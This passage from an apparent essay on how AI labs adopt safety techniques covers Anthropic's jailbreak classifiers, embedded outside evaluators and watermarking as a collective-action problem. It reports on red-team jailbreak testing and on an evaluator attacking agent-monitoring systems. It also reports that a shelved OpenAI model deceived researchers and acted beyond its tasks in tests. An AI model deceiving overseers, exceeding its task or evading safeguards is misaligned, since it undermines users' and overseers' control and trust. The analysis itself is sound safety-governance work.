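Researchers can reply that developers' priorities don't match the harm that occurs. Gao and colleagues compared their survey with 874 cases in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures. About 31 per cent of the cases involved irresponsible or unintended use, including relying too heavily on a system. Developers in the survey had rated this the least important of eight concerns. The public can notice and report some kinds of failure more easily than others, so the database can't show exactly how common each kind is.

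Ali and colleagues interviewed 25 people who were trying to put AI ethics into practice at technology companies, and they described more basic obstacles. According to Gao and colleagues' summary, the interviewees worked in unstable teams, saw their companies' practices drift from stated principles, and found that ethics had low priority. A reorganisation can especially hurt someone whose job is to persuade others, because she may no longer work with the engineers who had come to trust her. The interviews covered ethics in general, so they may not fully apply to technical safety teams.

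Researchers at AI companies may also be unable to publish what they find. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers for anything unflattering, and that most of their comments were about appearances rather than the quality of the research. He said this discouraged people from starting projects they might not be allowed to publish. Another former researcher said OpenAI set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its drawbacks. These accounts come from two people who have left, and other companies may behave differently. But if the accounts are right, some results never reach the engineers at other companies who could use them.

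Many of these complaints concern managers and communications staff more than engineers. Even if a safety team convinces every engineer it works with, a technique may go unused because someone else controls the budget or the release date.

### Why programmers use security tools

Security tools search a program's code for flaws that an attacker could exploit. Like most AI safety techniques, they are preventive innovations, and they can go unused for years. A flaw introduced in 1991 into X, a widely used system for displaying windows on a screen, went unnoticed until 2014, when a free tool found it. Several older tools could also have found it.

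Witschey, Zielinska and colleagues, in *Quantifying Developers' Adoption of Security Tools* (2015), investigated why programmers use these tools. They drew on 42 earlier interviews with professional developers. Everyone whose employer required the tools said they used them. Some of the others thought security didn't matter because only trusted people would use their software. One said a tool's interface made simple tasks "a nightmare".

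The researchers then surveyed developers at 14 companies and on five mailing lists. The developers used a five-point scale to rate how strongly they agreed with various statements, and the researchers calculated how much the odds of using security tools rose with each extra point.

| Statement, paraphrased | Odds of using the tools, for each extra point of agreement |
|---|---|
| I have seen what others do with security tools | × 4.46 |
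| My superiors expect me to use them | × 4.37 |
| They are worth the cost | × 3.95 |
| People who use them here have more prestige | × 3.16 |
| I often deal with colleagues who help make my software secure | × 2.12 |
| Security is very important for the software I work on | × 1.49 |

Suppose a developer has a 20 per cent chance of using the tools. If she agreed one point more strongly that she has seen others use them, her chance would rise to about 53 per cent. If she rated the importance of security one point higher, it would rise to only 27 per cent. If AI engineers are similar, letting them watch somebody use a safety technique may do more to spread it than warning them about the dangers of AI.

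The survey has serious weaknesses, however. Two thirds of the people who responded through their companies never used security tools, so the researchers looked for more users on mailing lists devoted to the tools. People on such lists have probably seen other people's work with the tools because they use the tools themselves. The researchers also tested each statement separately, so the figure for one may partly reflect another.

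Some respondents also rated how much they would trust different sources of information about tools. They generally trusted managers and other developers, were neutral about blogs and technical websites, and distrusted advertisements. Yet learning about tools from blogs predicted use slightly better than learning about them from other developers (× 2.84 compared with × 2.44). A blog post may make an engineer curious about a tool, even if she wants a colleague's opinion before relying on it.

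### Do engineers copy their colleagues?

Microsoft has much better data on what engineers do, though the data cover a coding tool. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) used company records to see when engineers first tried Copilot CLI, an AI agent that writes and edits programs. They followed engineers from January to April 2026 and checked which of each engineer's colleagues had used the tool in the previous two weeks.

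| Colleagues who had recently used the tool | Increase in the odds of trying it | Increase in the odds of continuing to use it |
|---|---|---|
| More than a quarter of those under the same manager's manager | 216% | 66% |
| The engineer's own manager | 82% | 22% |
| At least a quarter of the people with whom the engineer exchanges code reviews | 54% | Similar |

If an engineer without such colleagues had a 5 per cent chance of trying the tool in a given week, the effect in the first row would raise it to about 14 per cent. Seniority and years at the company made little difference. The comparisons allowed for the week and each engineer's large division, so a general rise in the tool's popularity can't explain the results.

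The data fit peer influence but don't prove it. Murphy-Hill and colleagues point out that engineers may adopt the same tool because similar people work together. The largest effect was among engineers who share a senior manager, and they may all have been told to try the tool rather than copied one another. If engineers mainly learned by watching one another, the people who review each other's code should probably matter most, but their effect was the smallest. But a quarter of someone's reviewers may be only one or two people, so the effects aren't strictly comparable.

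Copilot CLI also had an obvious advantage that most safety techniques lack. Early adopters of this tool and a rival one completed about 24 per cent more code changes than the researchers would have expected without the tools. An engineer and her colleagues could notice that increase within weeks.

Other channels can also work. *You probably use AI because your colleagues use AI* (Henley, 2026) describes a weekly newsletter that Google employees post in the company's toilets to share tools and good practice. Researchers found that it got developers to try new tools. A safety team could copy the idea at almost no cost.

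### Would working together help?

Mixed teams are the most obvious remedy. Witschey and colleagues suggest that security experts audit code alongside developers instead of sending them reports, and that the two groups sometimes write code together. They did not test either idea. The best support for both is that developers who often dealt with people working on security were more likely to use security tools.

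People can work closely with experts without being persuaded by them. A developer in the study by Gao and colleagues said he constantly consulted his company's legal and compliance teams and stopped if they said no. Following their decisions may not have taught him to make such decisions himself.

Researchers can also write production code, as some of OpenAI's RLHF team did when they moved to product work. Engineers who needed the technique could then learn it from people who had made it work. The case is encouraging, but customers wanted what RLHF did, so it might have been adopted anyway. Nobody seems to have compared safety techniques whose inventors joined a product team with similar ones whose inventors did not.

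The evidence on secondments, in which people work temporarily for another team or company, is equally thin. People who changed employers helped RLHF spread, and a secondment could transfer the same practical knowledge without anyone resigning. But the people who changed employers usually stayed for years and could build the technique themselves, which someone on secondment might not have time to do.

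Shared benchmarks would address the developers' complaint that they can't measure safety. If researchers and engineers agreed on a test in advance, they would have less to argue about when the results came in. For example, Google DeepMind's comparison of sparse autoencoders with linear probes led the team to change its own research plans. But a poor benchmark, such as an exam that a model can do well on by picking the longest answers, could persuade both groups of something false.

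### Outside evaluators inside the companies

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began giving outside evaluators places inside their companies. Anthropic announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that six METR employees had access similar to its own staff's. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

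In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

METR had already tried a less permanent arrangement for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. METR said that, unless the report noted otherwise, the companies had not redacted anything else important to its conclusions.

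These arrangements are mainly for judging risk, though the judgments can also change what a company does. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) assessed part of an Anthropic risk report. METR saw a draft of Anthropic's internal review and five passages left out of the public report, and received answers to more than two dozen questions. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to make the changes to the public report that its review anticipated. Those changes would improve the company's account of the risk without necessarily changing how engineers train or monitor a model.

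Other work by evaluators comes closer to introducing a technique. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses for security and for monitoring its AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. Engineers can fix these and may learn to look for similar ones. OpenAI also adopted some of METR's recommendations on testing gpt-oss. The evaluators passed on practical knowledge in both cases, but there is no public evidence yet that the new placements have led engineers to adopt a technique they weren't already using.

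Evaluators who have worked at frontier developers are close to Rogers's ideal, because they share the engineers' skills and background but know things about risk that the engineers may not. However, Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks, and engineers may be careful about what they show an examiner. The health worker in Peru had the same difficulty, as most of the women she visited called her a "dirt inspector". The outsider from the highlands saw the health worker as a friendly authority, and she boiled her water and put in a latrine.

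## What happens inside a lab between hearing of a technique and using it routinely?

Engineers who like a safety technique can't make it routine on their own. Someone has to approve it, adapt it to the company's products, pay for it and keep using it when a release is running late. Anthropic has taken one technique through most of these steps, using classifiers to screen what people ask its models and what the models answer. OpenAI decided in 2023 to give a team of safety researchers a fifth of its computing power, but according to later reports, the team received at most a tenth of the promised amount.

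### Five stages

Rogers divides the process in an organisation into five stages:

1. Agenda-setting. People notice a problem and look for a solution, or come across a new idea and look for a problem it could solve. Rogers thinks the process often starts with the idea, because most organisations have many problems and know of few solutions.
2. Matching. They consider how well the innovation fits the problem and try to foresee what would go wrong if they used it.
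3. Redefining and restructuring. They change the innovation to suit the organisation, and sometimes the organisation to suit the innovation, for instance by creating a new unit.
4. Clarifying. As more people use the innovation, they learn what it means for their work and correct misunderstandings and side effects.
5. Routinising. The innovation becomes part of ordinary work, and people stop thinking of it as something separate.

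The decision to adopt comes between matching and redefining, so three of the five stages come after it. An organisation can still abandon the technique during any of those three.

Moving too fast can ruin the later stages. In December 1974 Santa Clara County in California launched Dial-A-Ride, a bus service that people ordered by telephone, for all 1.2 million residents at once, although planners had recommended starting gradually. About 50,000 calls on the first day overwhelmed the telephone system, and the county had fewer than 75 vehicles available when it needed at least 210. The county closed nearly all the service the following May, after a court had also ruled that it must either stop the service or start negotiating to buy out the local taxi companies.

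The stages don't always come in order. Rogers cites a 1981 study by Pelz of three innovations, each adopted by eighteen American cities and counties. The stages usually came in the expected order when the idea came from outside, but they overlapped when it came from within. AI developers invent many of their own safety techniques, so their records are likely to show overlapping stages too.

Rogers also argues that organisations with expert staff, few rules and little central control propose more new ideas but find it harder to agree on one and put it into practice. A lab that lets its researchers follow their own interests might therefore publish on many safety techniques but use few of them.

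### Who decides?

Rogers distinguishes three kinds of decision. An optional decision is one person's own choice, such as an engineer's choice to scan her code for security flaws. In a collective decision, a group agrees on something that all its members then have to follow. In an authority decision, a few people with power or expertise decide for everyone else. Rogers's example is the president of a computer company who required all male employees to wear a white shirt, a conservative tie and a dark suit.

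Authority decisions are generally the fastest, but the people who have to carry them out may work around them. Most big safety measures at a lab probably need an authority decision, because no single engineer can change what the company requires before a release. How well the measure works can then depend on many optional decisions. For example, executives can order a monitoring system, but it only helps if staff take its alerts seriously.

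Car manufacturers faced the same problem with seat belts, which only protect people who fasten them. In 1974 a federal law required new American cars to have a device that kept the engine from starting until the driver and front passenger had buckled up. The public disliked it so much that Congress reversed the law within about a year. A safety test that can block a launch is also hard to ignore, and may create similar pressure to remove it.

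An innovation may also need a champion. Rogers, quoted by the National Academies Press, defines a champion as a charismatic person whose support overcomes other people's indifference or resistance. Powerful champions can help, but colleagues find junior ones easier to approach.

Relying on a champion is risky. Rogers gives the example of Joe Blanchard, the principal of Troy School in Michigan, who introduced computer-generated flexible timetables in 1965. Most teachers were enthusiastic, but 13 of the 35 opposed the change from the start, and Blanchard did too little to involve the school board and the superintendent. Parents complained that their children were skipping classes. Blanchard resigned in 1967. His supporters kept the timetables going but grew tired of fighting for them, and the board ended the scheme after its fifth year.

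### Anthropic's classifiers before adoption

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) focuses mainly on preventing universal jailbreaks, which work on the great majority of questions in a dangerous field. Someone without training would need reliable answers to many questions to make a chemical weapon, so a jailbreak that worked only occasionally would be much less useful to them.

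Their defence uses two classifiers, which are language models trained to recognise harmful text. One reads the user's request, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through. The researchers write rules for what is and isn't allowed, then have a language model generate training examples from those rules. To cover a new danger, they can change the rules and generate new examples.

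Anthropic started from a problem rather than a technique. Its frontier safety framework required stronger safeguards for any model that reached the weapons threshold, and Sharma and colleagues did their research as part of the company's commitments under the framework.

For the matching stage, the researchers invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Nobody got it to answer all ten test questions in even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. But the prototype refused far too many harmless requests, so the researchers built a more practical second version. They tested this version with automated jailbreak attempts and measured its effect on real traffic.

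The human testing was therefore done on the prototype, while the figures for extra compute and refusals came from the second version. Sharma and colleagues had good evidence that classifiers could be very robust and that they could add fairly little compute and few refusals, but weaker evidence that one system could do both.

### From adoption to everyday use

According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), after releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet the company expected future models to come close to its threshold for weapons capabilities. It decided to protect its next most advanced model even if it had not yet established that this was necessary, partly so that it could start improving the safeguards early. It released that model, Claude Opus 4, with classifiers in May 2025, while it was still determining whether the model needed them, and reserved the right to turn them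 off.

The company also adapted the classifiers to its business. Unlike Santa Clara County, it began with one model and one danger, biological weapons, so early mistakes would affect fewer people. Organisations it had vetted could get exemptions. More powerful classifiers checked conversations afterwards, when speed mattered less. Anthropic paid outsiders to report jailbreaks and aimed to strengthen the classifiers against a new one within days or weeks.

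Some of what Anthropic learned contradicted its earlier account. Sharma and colleagues had described the second version as practical to deploy. A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues wrote in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) that its refusals and the computing power it needed had made it less practical. Several people, including Sharma, worked on both papers.

Cunningham and colleagues improved the system in three steps. They first replaced the pair with a single classifier that reads each answer together with the request, which increased the compute needed by about 50 per cent. They then had a classifier that uses less compute screen everything and pass only the suspicious tenth to a stronger one. Together with newer models and better engineering, this cut the compute needed for the single classifier by a factor of 5.4. Finally, they used linear probes, the simple classifiers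 that had outperformed sparse autoencoders in Google DeepMind's tests. Probes need almost no extra compute because they reuse activations that the main model has already computed. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) discusses the same approach of using probes first and more compute-intensive classifiers second.

| Version | Protection | Refusals | Added computing |
|---|---|---|---|
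| Prototype | No universal jailbreak in an estimated 3,000 hours or more of testing | Too many for practical use | — |
| Second version, January 2025 | Refused over 95% of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without classifiers | Up by 0.38 percentage points on real traffic | 23.7% |
| Classifiers on Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Testers found a few potentially effective jailbreaks, for which Anthropic had identified remedies | Significantly fewer false alarms than in the research phase | "Moderate" |
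| Cheaper system, January 2026 | No universal jailbreak in over 1,700 hours of testing | Flagged 0.05% of real traffic | One fortieth of the single classifier's cost |

The rates for the second version and the cheaper system correspond to about 3,800 and 500 refusals per million exchanges. They are not strictly comparable, because Anthropic ran the cheaper system on real traffic without letting it block anything. Both rates may also include some requests that should have been refused.

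By a rough calculation, the classifiers' computing cost may have fallen from nearly a quarter of the cost of running the main model to about 1 per cent. If the original pair added 23.7 per cent, the single classifier would have added about 36 per cent (23.7 × 1.5), and the final system, at one-fortieth of that, about 0.9 per cent. The true figure depends on which model the classifiers protect, but the lower cost is much easier to defend to a product manager.

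The evidence for better protection is less clear. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts on the older pair of classifiers, and two in 226,000 attempts on the single classifier. The single classifier's rate is about half as high, but with so few discoveries, a result at least this favourable to it would occur about a quarter of the time even if the two systems were equally strong and each discovery were independent. Experts outside the reward programme also found universal jailbreaks for the two-step system that came next, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

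Anthropic has documented the problem, the tests, the decision and the main changes to the classifiers. The stages overlapped, as Pelz's study would suggest for an in-house invention, since the researchers redesigned the classifiers both before and after the company adopted them. We can only guess that the test results persuaded executives or that the classifiers had a champion. Routine use is also an inference, but a reasonable one, because Claude Fable 5, released in 2026, also had classifiers for biology requests. This suggests that Anthropic now expects its most capable general-use models to have them.

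### OpenAI's promise to the superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work on superalignment, the problem of controlling AI systems much more capable than people. It promised the team 20 per cent of its computing power over four years, according to Quartz. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, who had helped develop RLHF.

Both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited people familiar with the team's work who said it never received the promised resources. Quartz summarised reports that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. OODA Loop relays a team member's account that the company often denied requests for even a fraction of the promised amount. On leaving, Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune,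 2024). In 2026 the New Yorker put the team's share at about 1 to 2 per cent, on the oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew.

Much of this account comes from unnamed people, some of whom may have left OpenAI on bad terms. OpenAI had also given itself four years, so it could have planned to provide most of the computing power later. But it disbanded the team after ten months, and the reported share was far below the 20 per cent that an even rate would have required. Goldman (2024) noted a Bloomberg report that OpenAI would fold the team into its broader research, so some of the work may have continued in another form.

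In Rogers's terms, OpenAI had made the decision and created a new unit, but did not give the unit what it needed. The promise may also have lost its most powerful champion, Sutskever, well before the team closed. Goldman writes that Sutskever had seemed to disappear from view after the board removed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023 and then reinstated him.

Anthropic's classifiers were harder to neglect because they were tied to a product. Under its own framework, Anthropic needed stronger safeguards before it could release a model that had crossed the weapons threshold. OpenAI could miss its computing target without delaying any launch, and every chip it gave the superalignment team was one that a product team couldn't use. The comparison isn't perfect, since Anthropic was adopting a working technique and OpenAI was funding research with no certain result. Still, a lab seems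 more likely to keep a commitment if breaking it would stop something that executives want.

### The assimilation gap

Fichman and Kemerer (1999), in *The Illusory Diffusion of Innovation*, studied what they call assimilation gaps, which occur when many firms acquire a new information technology but few use it widely. The adoption curve then looks very different depending on whether a researcher counts acquisition or use, just as hybrid corn in Iowa looked more widespread when measured by farmers growing it than by acreage planted.

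Suppose nine of ten labs have built a tool for monitoring their AI agents, but only two use it on every agent. A researcher who knows only the first figure may conclude that the technique has succeeded and start promoting another, even though seven of the nine labs still need help adopting this one fully.

People inside an organisation can disagree about whether it has adopted something. Rogers describes a survey of officials in 276 American cities about three budgeting methods. The chief administrator and the finance officer agreed on whether their city had adopted the method 86 per cent of the time for one, 70 per cent for another and 60 per cent for the third. Asking one executive at each AI developer about its safety techniques could produce similar errors, so researchers would do better to ask several people and check their answers against records.

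### Why organisations fail to use what they adopt

In *Innovation Implementation*, Klein and Knight (2005) compare adopting an innovation without using it to buying an exercise machine and never getting on it. They cite observers' estimates that about half or more of attempts to introduce major technological and administrative changes fail. These estimates are not counts, and "failure" can mean many things, but an innovation can clearly disappoint because people use it badly or seldom.

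Klein and Sorra (1996), in *The challenge of innovation implementation*, proposed that how well people use an innovation depends on the organisation's climate for it, meaning how far employees share the view that using it is important, and on how well it fits the values of its intended users. An engineer who sees safety tests as part of good engineering will probably look into a strange result, while one who sees them as paperwork may do just enough to get the release approved. Pressure from executives could make both engineers run the tests, but it would be less effective at making them curious about the results.

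Holahan, Aronson and colleagues, in *Implementing computer technology*, later tested this model in 69 schools that were introducing computers into science teaching, and reported strong support. Klein and Knight describe a study of 39 factories introducing planning software, in which a better climate also predicted greater use, though success may have improved the climate too.

Managers' support is one of six factors that Klein and Knight consider important. Without it, employees tend to assume an innovation is a passing fad and wait for it to go away. Support seems to matter more when employees must work together to use the innovation, which is true of most safety measures that affect a release. Researchers may train a classifier, for example, but other people must run it on the company's servers and deal with customers whose requests it blocks.

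Managers also need patience, because even a good innovation usually makes performance worse at first. Anthropic's early classifiers were expensive and refused too much, and it took at least a year to bring the cost down. A company that judged them only on the first version might have dropped them. But patience can also lead managers to keep a bad technique, so they need some way to tell whether it is improving slowly or not at all.

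### Measuring routine use

A lab could track several measures to find out whether a technique has become routine. Outsiders would need its cooperation for most of them.

| Measure | An example | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of releases covered | In May 2025 Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 under its higher safety level, but not Claude Sonnet 4 | Sonnet 4 was less capable, so full coverage may not have been necessary |
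| Share of use covered | Vetted organisations could be exempt from Anthropic's classifiers | One large exempt customer may account for more use than thousands of small ones |
| Share of promised resources delivered | The superalignment team reportedly got 5 to 10 per cent of its promised computing power | A team can spend its whole budget and achieve nothing |
| Time taken to fix a known fault | Anthropic aimed to respond to new jailbreaks within days or weeks | A quick fix may stop only the reported version of a problem |
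| Releases that went ahead after failing a test | A company could publish each failure and what it did next | An easy test produces few failures |

Anthropic announced its decisions on Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 together, so a simple count of models would give the classifiers 50 per cent coverage at that launch. Counting only models that needed the safeguard would be more meaningful, but the company would then also decide which models to count, just as it decides which releases deserve a system card. An outside evaluator could reduce this problem by checking those decisions.

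The last measure, whether a test can stop a launch, is probably the hardest to satisfy without taking the test seriously. A lab can run a test before every release and ignore the results, but if the test can stop a launch, the people running it have some power over the people who want to ship the product.

### Did the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra show that testing was routine?

OpenAI provided a rare public example in September 2026, when it confirmed that it would not release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI had planned to launch it in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), which draws on a Wall Street Journal report, states that the model had failed to follow instructions in internal tests,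 tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond the scope of its tasks. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) gives the same basic explanation, citing the New York Times.

If a lab tests twenty models and releases all of them, either the models were safe enough or the test results could not have stopped a release. A single cancellation because of test results rules out the second explanation. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra for this reason, even though it expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. Test results had already delayed the earlier Astra model.

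However, one cancellation doesn't show that a failed test always stops a launch. Executives may have followed a rule they had set in advance, or they may have decided from the results that this model was too risky. That judgment would still be a good one, but it would depend on who was in charge and how much pressure they were under. Testing would be closer to routine in Rogers's sense if failing a test stopped the release by default and somebody had to justify any exception in writing.

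OpenAI also had commercial reasons to hold the model back. Customers who give an AI agent access to their files and accounts don't want it to exceed its instructions or lie about what it has done. Waiting was also easier because the company had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two other models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the week before.

Better evidence would be OpenAI holding back a model because of a danger its customers were unlikely to notice, such as giving a few people too much help with a biological weapon, even though a competitor was about to overtake it. Commercial caution would then be a much weaker explanation. Researchers could also compare the company's written thresholds with the results for every model it tested, including those it released, since the public hears about cancelled launches but may never hear that a model narrowly failed a test and went on sale anyway.

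## What if a safety measure works only when nearly every developer adopts it?

Such a measure can spread without outside help if each developer wants to use it once enough others do. If each developer instead gains by holding out while its competitors adopt, winning over more companies won't persuade the last ones, and someone has to make holding out less attractive. Developers seem to have held back from watermarking AI-written text for this reason until a European Union (EU) law required it. By contrast, a developer benefits from keeping its model's written reasoning readable even if no other developer does the same. Promises to pause are harder to classify, because a company would say much the same in public whether it wanted to join a general pause or hoped to profit while others paused.

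### Benefits that depend on other developers

RLHF made a developer's model more useful regardless of what competitors did. A filter that blocks weapons requests also benefits the developer that adopts it, but how much it protects the public depends on whether other developers adopt one too. Suppose ten companies offer equally capable models, and nine of them block questions about making biological weapons. Each of the nine protects its reputation by making its own model less likely to help an attacker. But an attacker who keeps trying will eventually find the tenth company, so the public is much less safe than one might expect from 90 per cent adoption.

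Other measures bring little benefit unless competitors adopt them too. If one company stops training larger models for six months because it thinks they are dangerous, and the others carry on, those models still get built, perhaps slightly later. The company loses six months and makes little difference to the danger.

### Critical mass

In 1987 Lynn Markus, who studied information systems, published a theory of how interactive media such as the telephone spread. As TFI, a technology forecasting firm, explains it, every new user makes such a medium more valuable to all the other potential users. Going from ten telephone subscribers to twenty, for example, raises the number of possible pairs from 45 to 190. Markus argued that either nearly everyone in a community or nobody therefore tends to end up using the medium, since the first users give up if too few people join them. By contrast, a farmer's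 harvest of hybrid corn hardly depended on whether his neighbours had planted it too.

Oliver, Marwell and Teixeira (1985), in *A Theory of the Critical Mass. I*, show that collective action depends heavily on whether early or late contributions achieve more. They imagine residents calling city hall about a pothole. In a middle-class area, the first call raises the chance of a repair to 40 per cent, the second to 70 and the third to 80, so most residents can leave the calling to someone else. In a poor area with little political influence, the first twenty calls raise the chance to only 1 per cent and the next twenty to 10 per cent, but another twenty raise it to 90 per cent. Nobody there wants to be among the first callers, but the fiftieth caller has a good reason to call.

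In lecture notes on the theory, Oliver (2004) says there is no free-rider problem when each contribution achieves more than the one before. The difficulty is getting started, so Oliver and colleagues think agreements are most useful in these cases. For example, forty residents who promise one another to call have mostly solved the problem of getting started.

A few people with a lot at stake can also start a collective effort. Oliver and colleagues describe a neighbourhood of 1,000 homes, where each home will lose $20,000 in value if the local school closes. Hiring a lawyer who could save the school costs $100,000, which is more than any ordinary homeowner would pay alone. But a builder with fifty unsold houses stands to lose $1 million, so he would pay the full fee himself. Oliver and colleagues call people like him the critical mass, while Rogers uses the term for a certain number of adopters.

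Google developed a text watermarking method called SynthID-Text and published it in 2024, and Anthropic now uses a version of it. The cost of inventing a method doesn't depend on how many companies use it. In such cases, Oliver and Marwell argue in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action*, larger groups are more likely to succeed because they are more likely to include somebody willing to pay. Having more developers would therefore make it more likely that someone invents a good watermark, but harder to get every developer to use one.

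### Ten developers with different thresholds

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, gives each person a threshold, which is the number of others who must act before that person does. His main example is a riot, but he also applies the model to innovations. A developer with a threshold of 0 adopts a technique even if nobody else has, and one with a threshold of 3 waits until three others have adopted it. If *n* developers have adopted so far, then in the next round

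new total = number of developers whose threshold is *n* or less.

Adoption stops when the total no longer changes. Consider two industries of ten developers that differ in a single threshold.

| Industry | Thresholds | Total adopters in successive rounds |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1, 2, 3, and so on up to 10 |
| Second | 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1, then no change |

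In the first industry, each adoption triggers the next. In the second, one developer adopts and the other nine wait, because none of them has a threshold of 1. The average threshold is 4.5 in the first industry and 4.6 in the second, so a survey of attitudes would find almost no difference between them. A journalist might still call the first industry responsible and the second reckless, but Granovetter warns against inferring what people want from what their group ends up doing.

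The same thing happens in larger groups. Suppose the thresholds of 100 people follow a bell curve with an average of 25. Granovetter's formula gives about 4 rioters if the standard deviation is 12, and nearly 100 if it is 13.

In the second industry, one more adopter would be enough to bring in all the others. If any of the nine waiting developers adopted the technique, even the one with a threshold of 9, there would be two adopters. Both developers with a threshold of 2 would then join, and the rest would follow. Someone promoting the technique could therefore pay one company to adopt it, or ask several to sign an agreement that takes effect only when enough of them have signed.

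No one knows the thresholds of real AI developers. The model also counts every adopter equally, whereas a company might care only about its closest competitor. And developers can respond only to adoptions they can see, so the model is of little use for a measure as secret as pretraining data filtering.

### Two games

Granovetter's model assumes that adopting becomes more attractive as others adopt, but sometimes holding out becomes more attractive instead. The difference is easiest to see with invented payoffs for two developers, A and B. Each cell lists A's payoff first and B's second.

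| Both want to adopt if the other does | B adopts | B holds out |
|---|---|---|
| A adopts | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A holds out | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B adopts, A gets 4 by adopting and 3 by holding out, so A adopts. If B holds out, A gets 0 by adopting and 2 by holding out, so A holds out. The developers can therefore get stuck at 2 each, although both would prefer 4. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each player needs assurance that the other will adopt. If A thinks that B will adopt with probability *p*, A expects 4*p* from adopting and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) from holding out. Adopting is better when *p* is more than two thirds, so a credible announcement from B could be enough to persuade A to adopt.

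Now suppose that a developer which holds out alone gets 5 instead of 3, perhaps because it wins customers from the other.

| Each gains by holding out | B adopts | B holds out |
|---|---|---|
| A adopts | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| A holds out | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

This is the prisoner's dilemma. Whatever B does, A does better by holding out, and the same is true for B, so both hold out and end up with 2 each. Assurance doesn't help, because the more certain A is that B will adopt, the more A expects to gain by not adopting. Critical mass doesn't help either, because with ten developers, the last one may have the most to gain from holding out when the other nine have adopted. LibreTexts' *Frameworks for collective action* traces this pessimism to the economist Mancur Olson, who argued in 1965 that groups of rational, self-interested people should be expected to fail at collective action.

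Olson's conclusion depends on the payoffs staying the same. Suppose a regulator fined any developer 3 points for holding out. If B adopted, A would get 4 points by adopting and 2 by holding out. If B held out, A would get 0 by adopting and −1 by holding out. Both would then adopt. Repetition can also help, provided B can see what A did. If A holds out once and B then stops adopting, A gains 1 point in that round and loses 2 in every later one.

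### Watermarks in text

A language model often has several suitable next words and normally picks among them at random. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that the watermark replaces the usual random number with one calculated from a secret key and the preceding words. Readers notice nothing, but someone with the key can test whether the word choices fit the pattern. The test needs a fairly long passage and has less evidence to use in computer code, where many choices are fixed.

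Watermarking has almost no alignment tax in the usual sense. Google DeepMind watermarked some of the responses from its Gemini chatbot and found no significant difference in users' ratings. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the EU's code of practice on marking AI content, says quality suffers only in texts shorter than about 150 words.

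Some users don't want anyone to know that they used AI. Willison (2024) quotes a Wall Street Journal report on OpenAI's own surveys from April 2023. People worldwide supported a tool for detecting AI text by four to one, but nearly 30 per cent of ChatGPT users said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival did not. OpenAI had a working watermark by then but still hadn't released it more than a year later. Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again* quotes the same report, in which a person familiar with the project said that releasing it was "just a matter of pressing a button".

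The survey's question describes a prisoner's dilemma almost exactly, with the rival that doesn't watermark its text as the lone holdout. Survey respondents may exaggerate what they would do, and OpenAI also said it was waiting because people could defeat the watermark by translating the text or having another model reword it. But this weakness is partly a result of incomplete adoption, since a model that watermarked its own output would leave a new mark when it reworded the text.

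Suppose that half of the essays a teacher receives are AI-written, that a detector recognises 90 per cent of marked essays, and that it never flags others by mistake. If a share *m* of the AI-written essays come from models with watermarks, the probability that an essay without a detected mark is AI-written is

(1 − 0.9*m*) / (2 − 0.9*m*).

| Share of AI-written essays from models with watermarks | Chance that an essay with no detected mark is AI-written |
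|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 50% | 35% |
| 90% | 16% |
| 100% | 9% |

Each extra tenth of the market reduces the teacher's uncertainty by more than the one before, as with the later calls in the poor neighbourhood. This calculation is too optimistic if students who want to cheat switch to a model without a watermark, because the teacher then learns almost nothing from a missing mark until every convenient model has one. Willison concluded that watermarking was ineffective and a competitive disadvantage for any company that tried it.

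Even if only one company watermarks its text, a detected mark is useful evidence that a model wrote an essay. But the benefit goes to a teacher checking essays, who usually isn't the one paying for the model. Each company has its own key, so the teacher needs a separate test for each. Ten tests that each wrongly flag 1 per cent of human essays will together flag nearly 10 per cent, if their mistakes are independent.

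### What changed when the EU required marks

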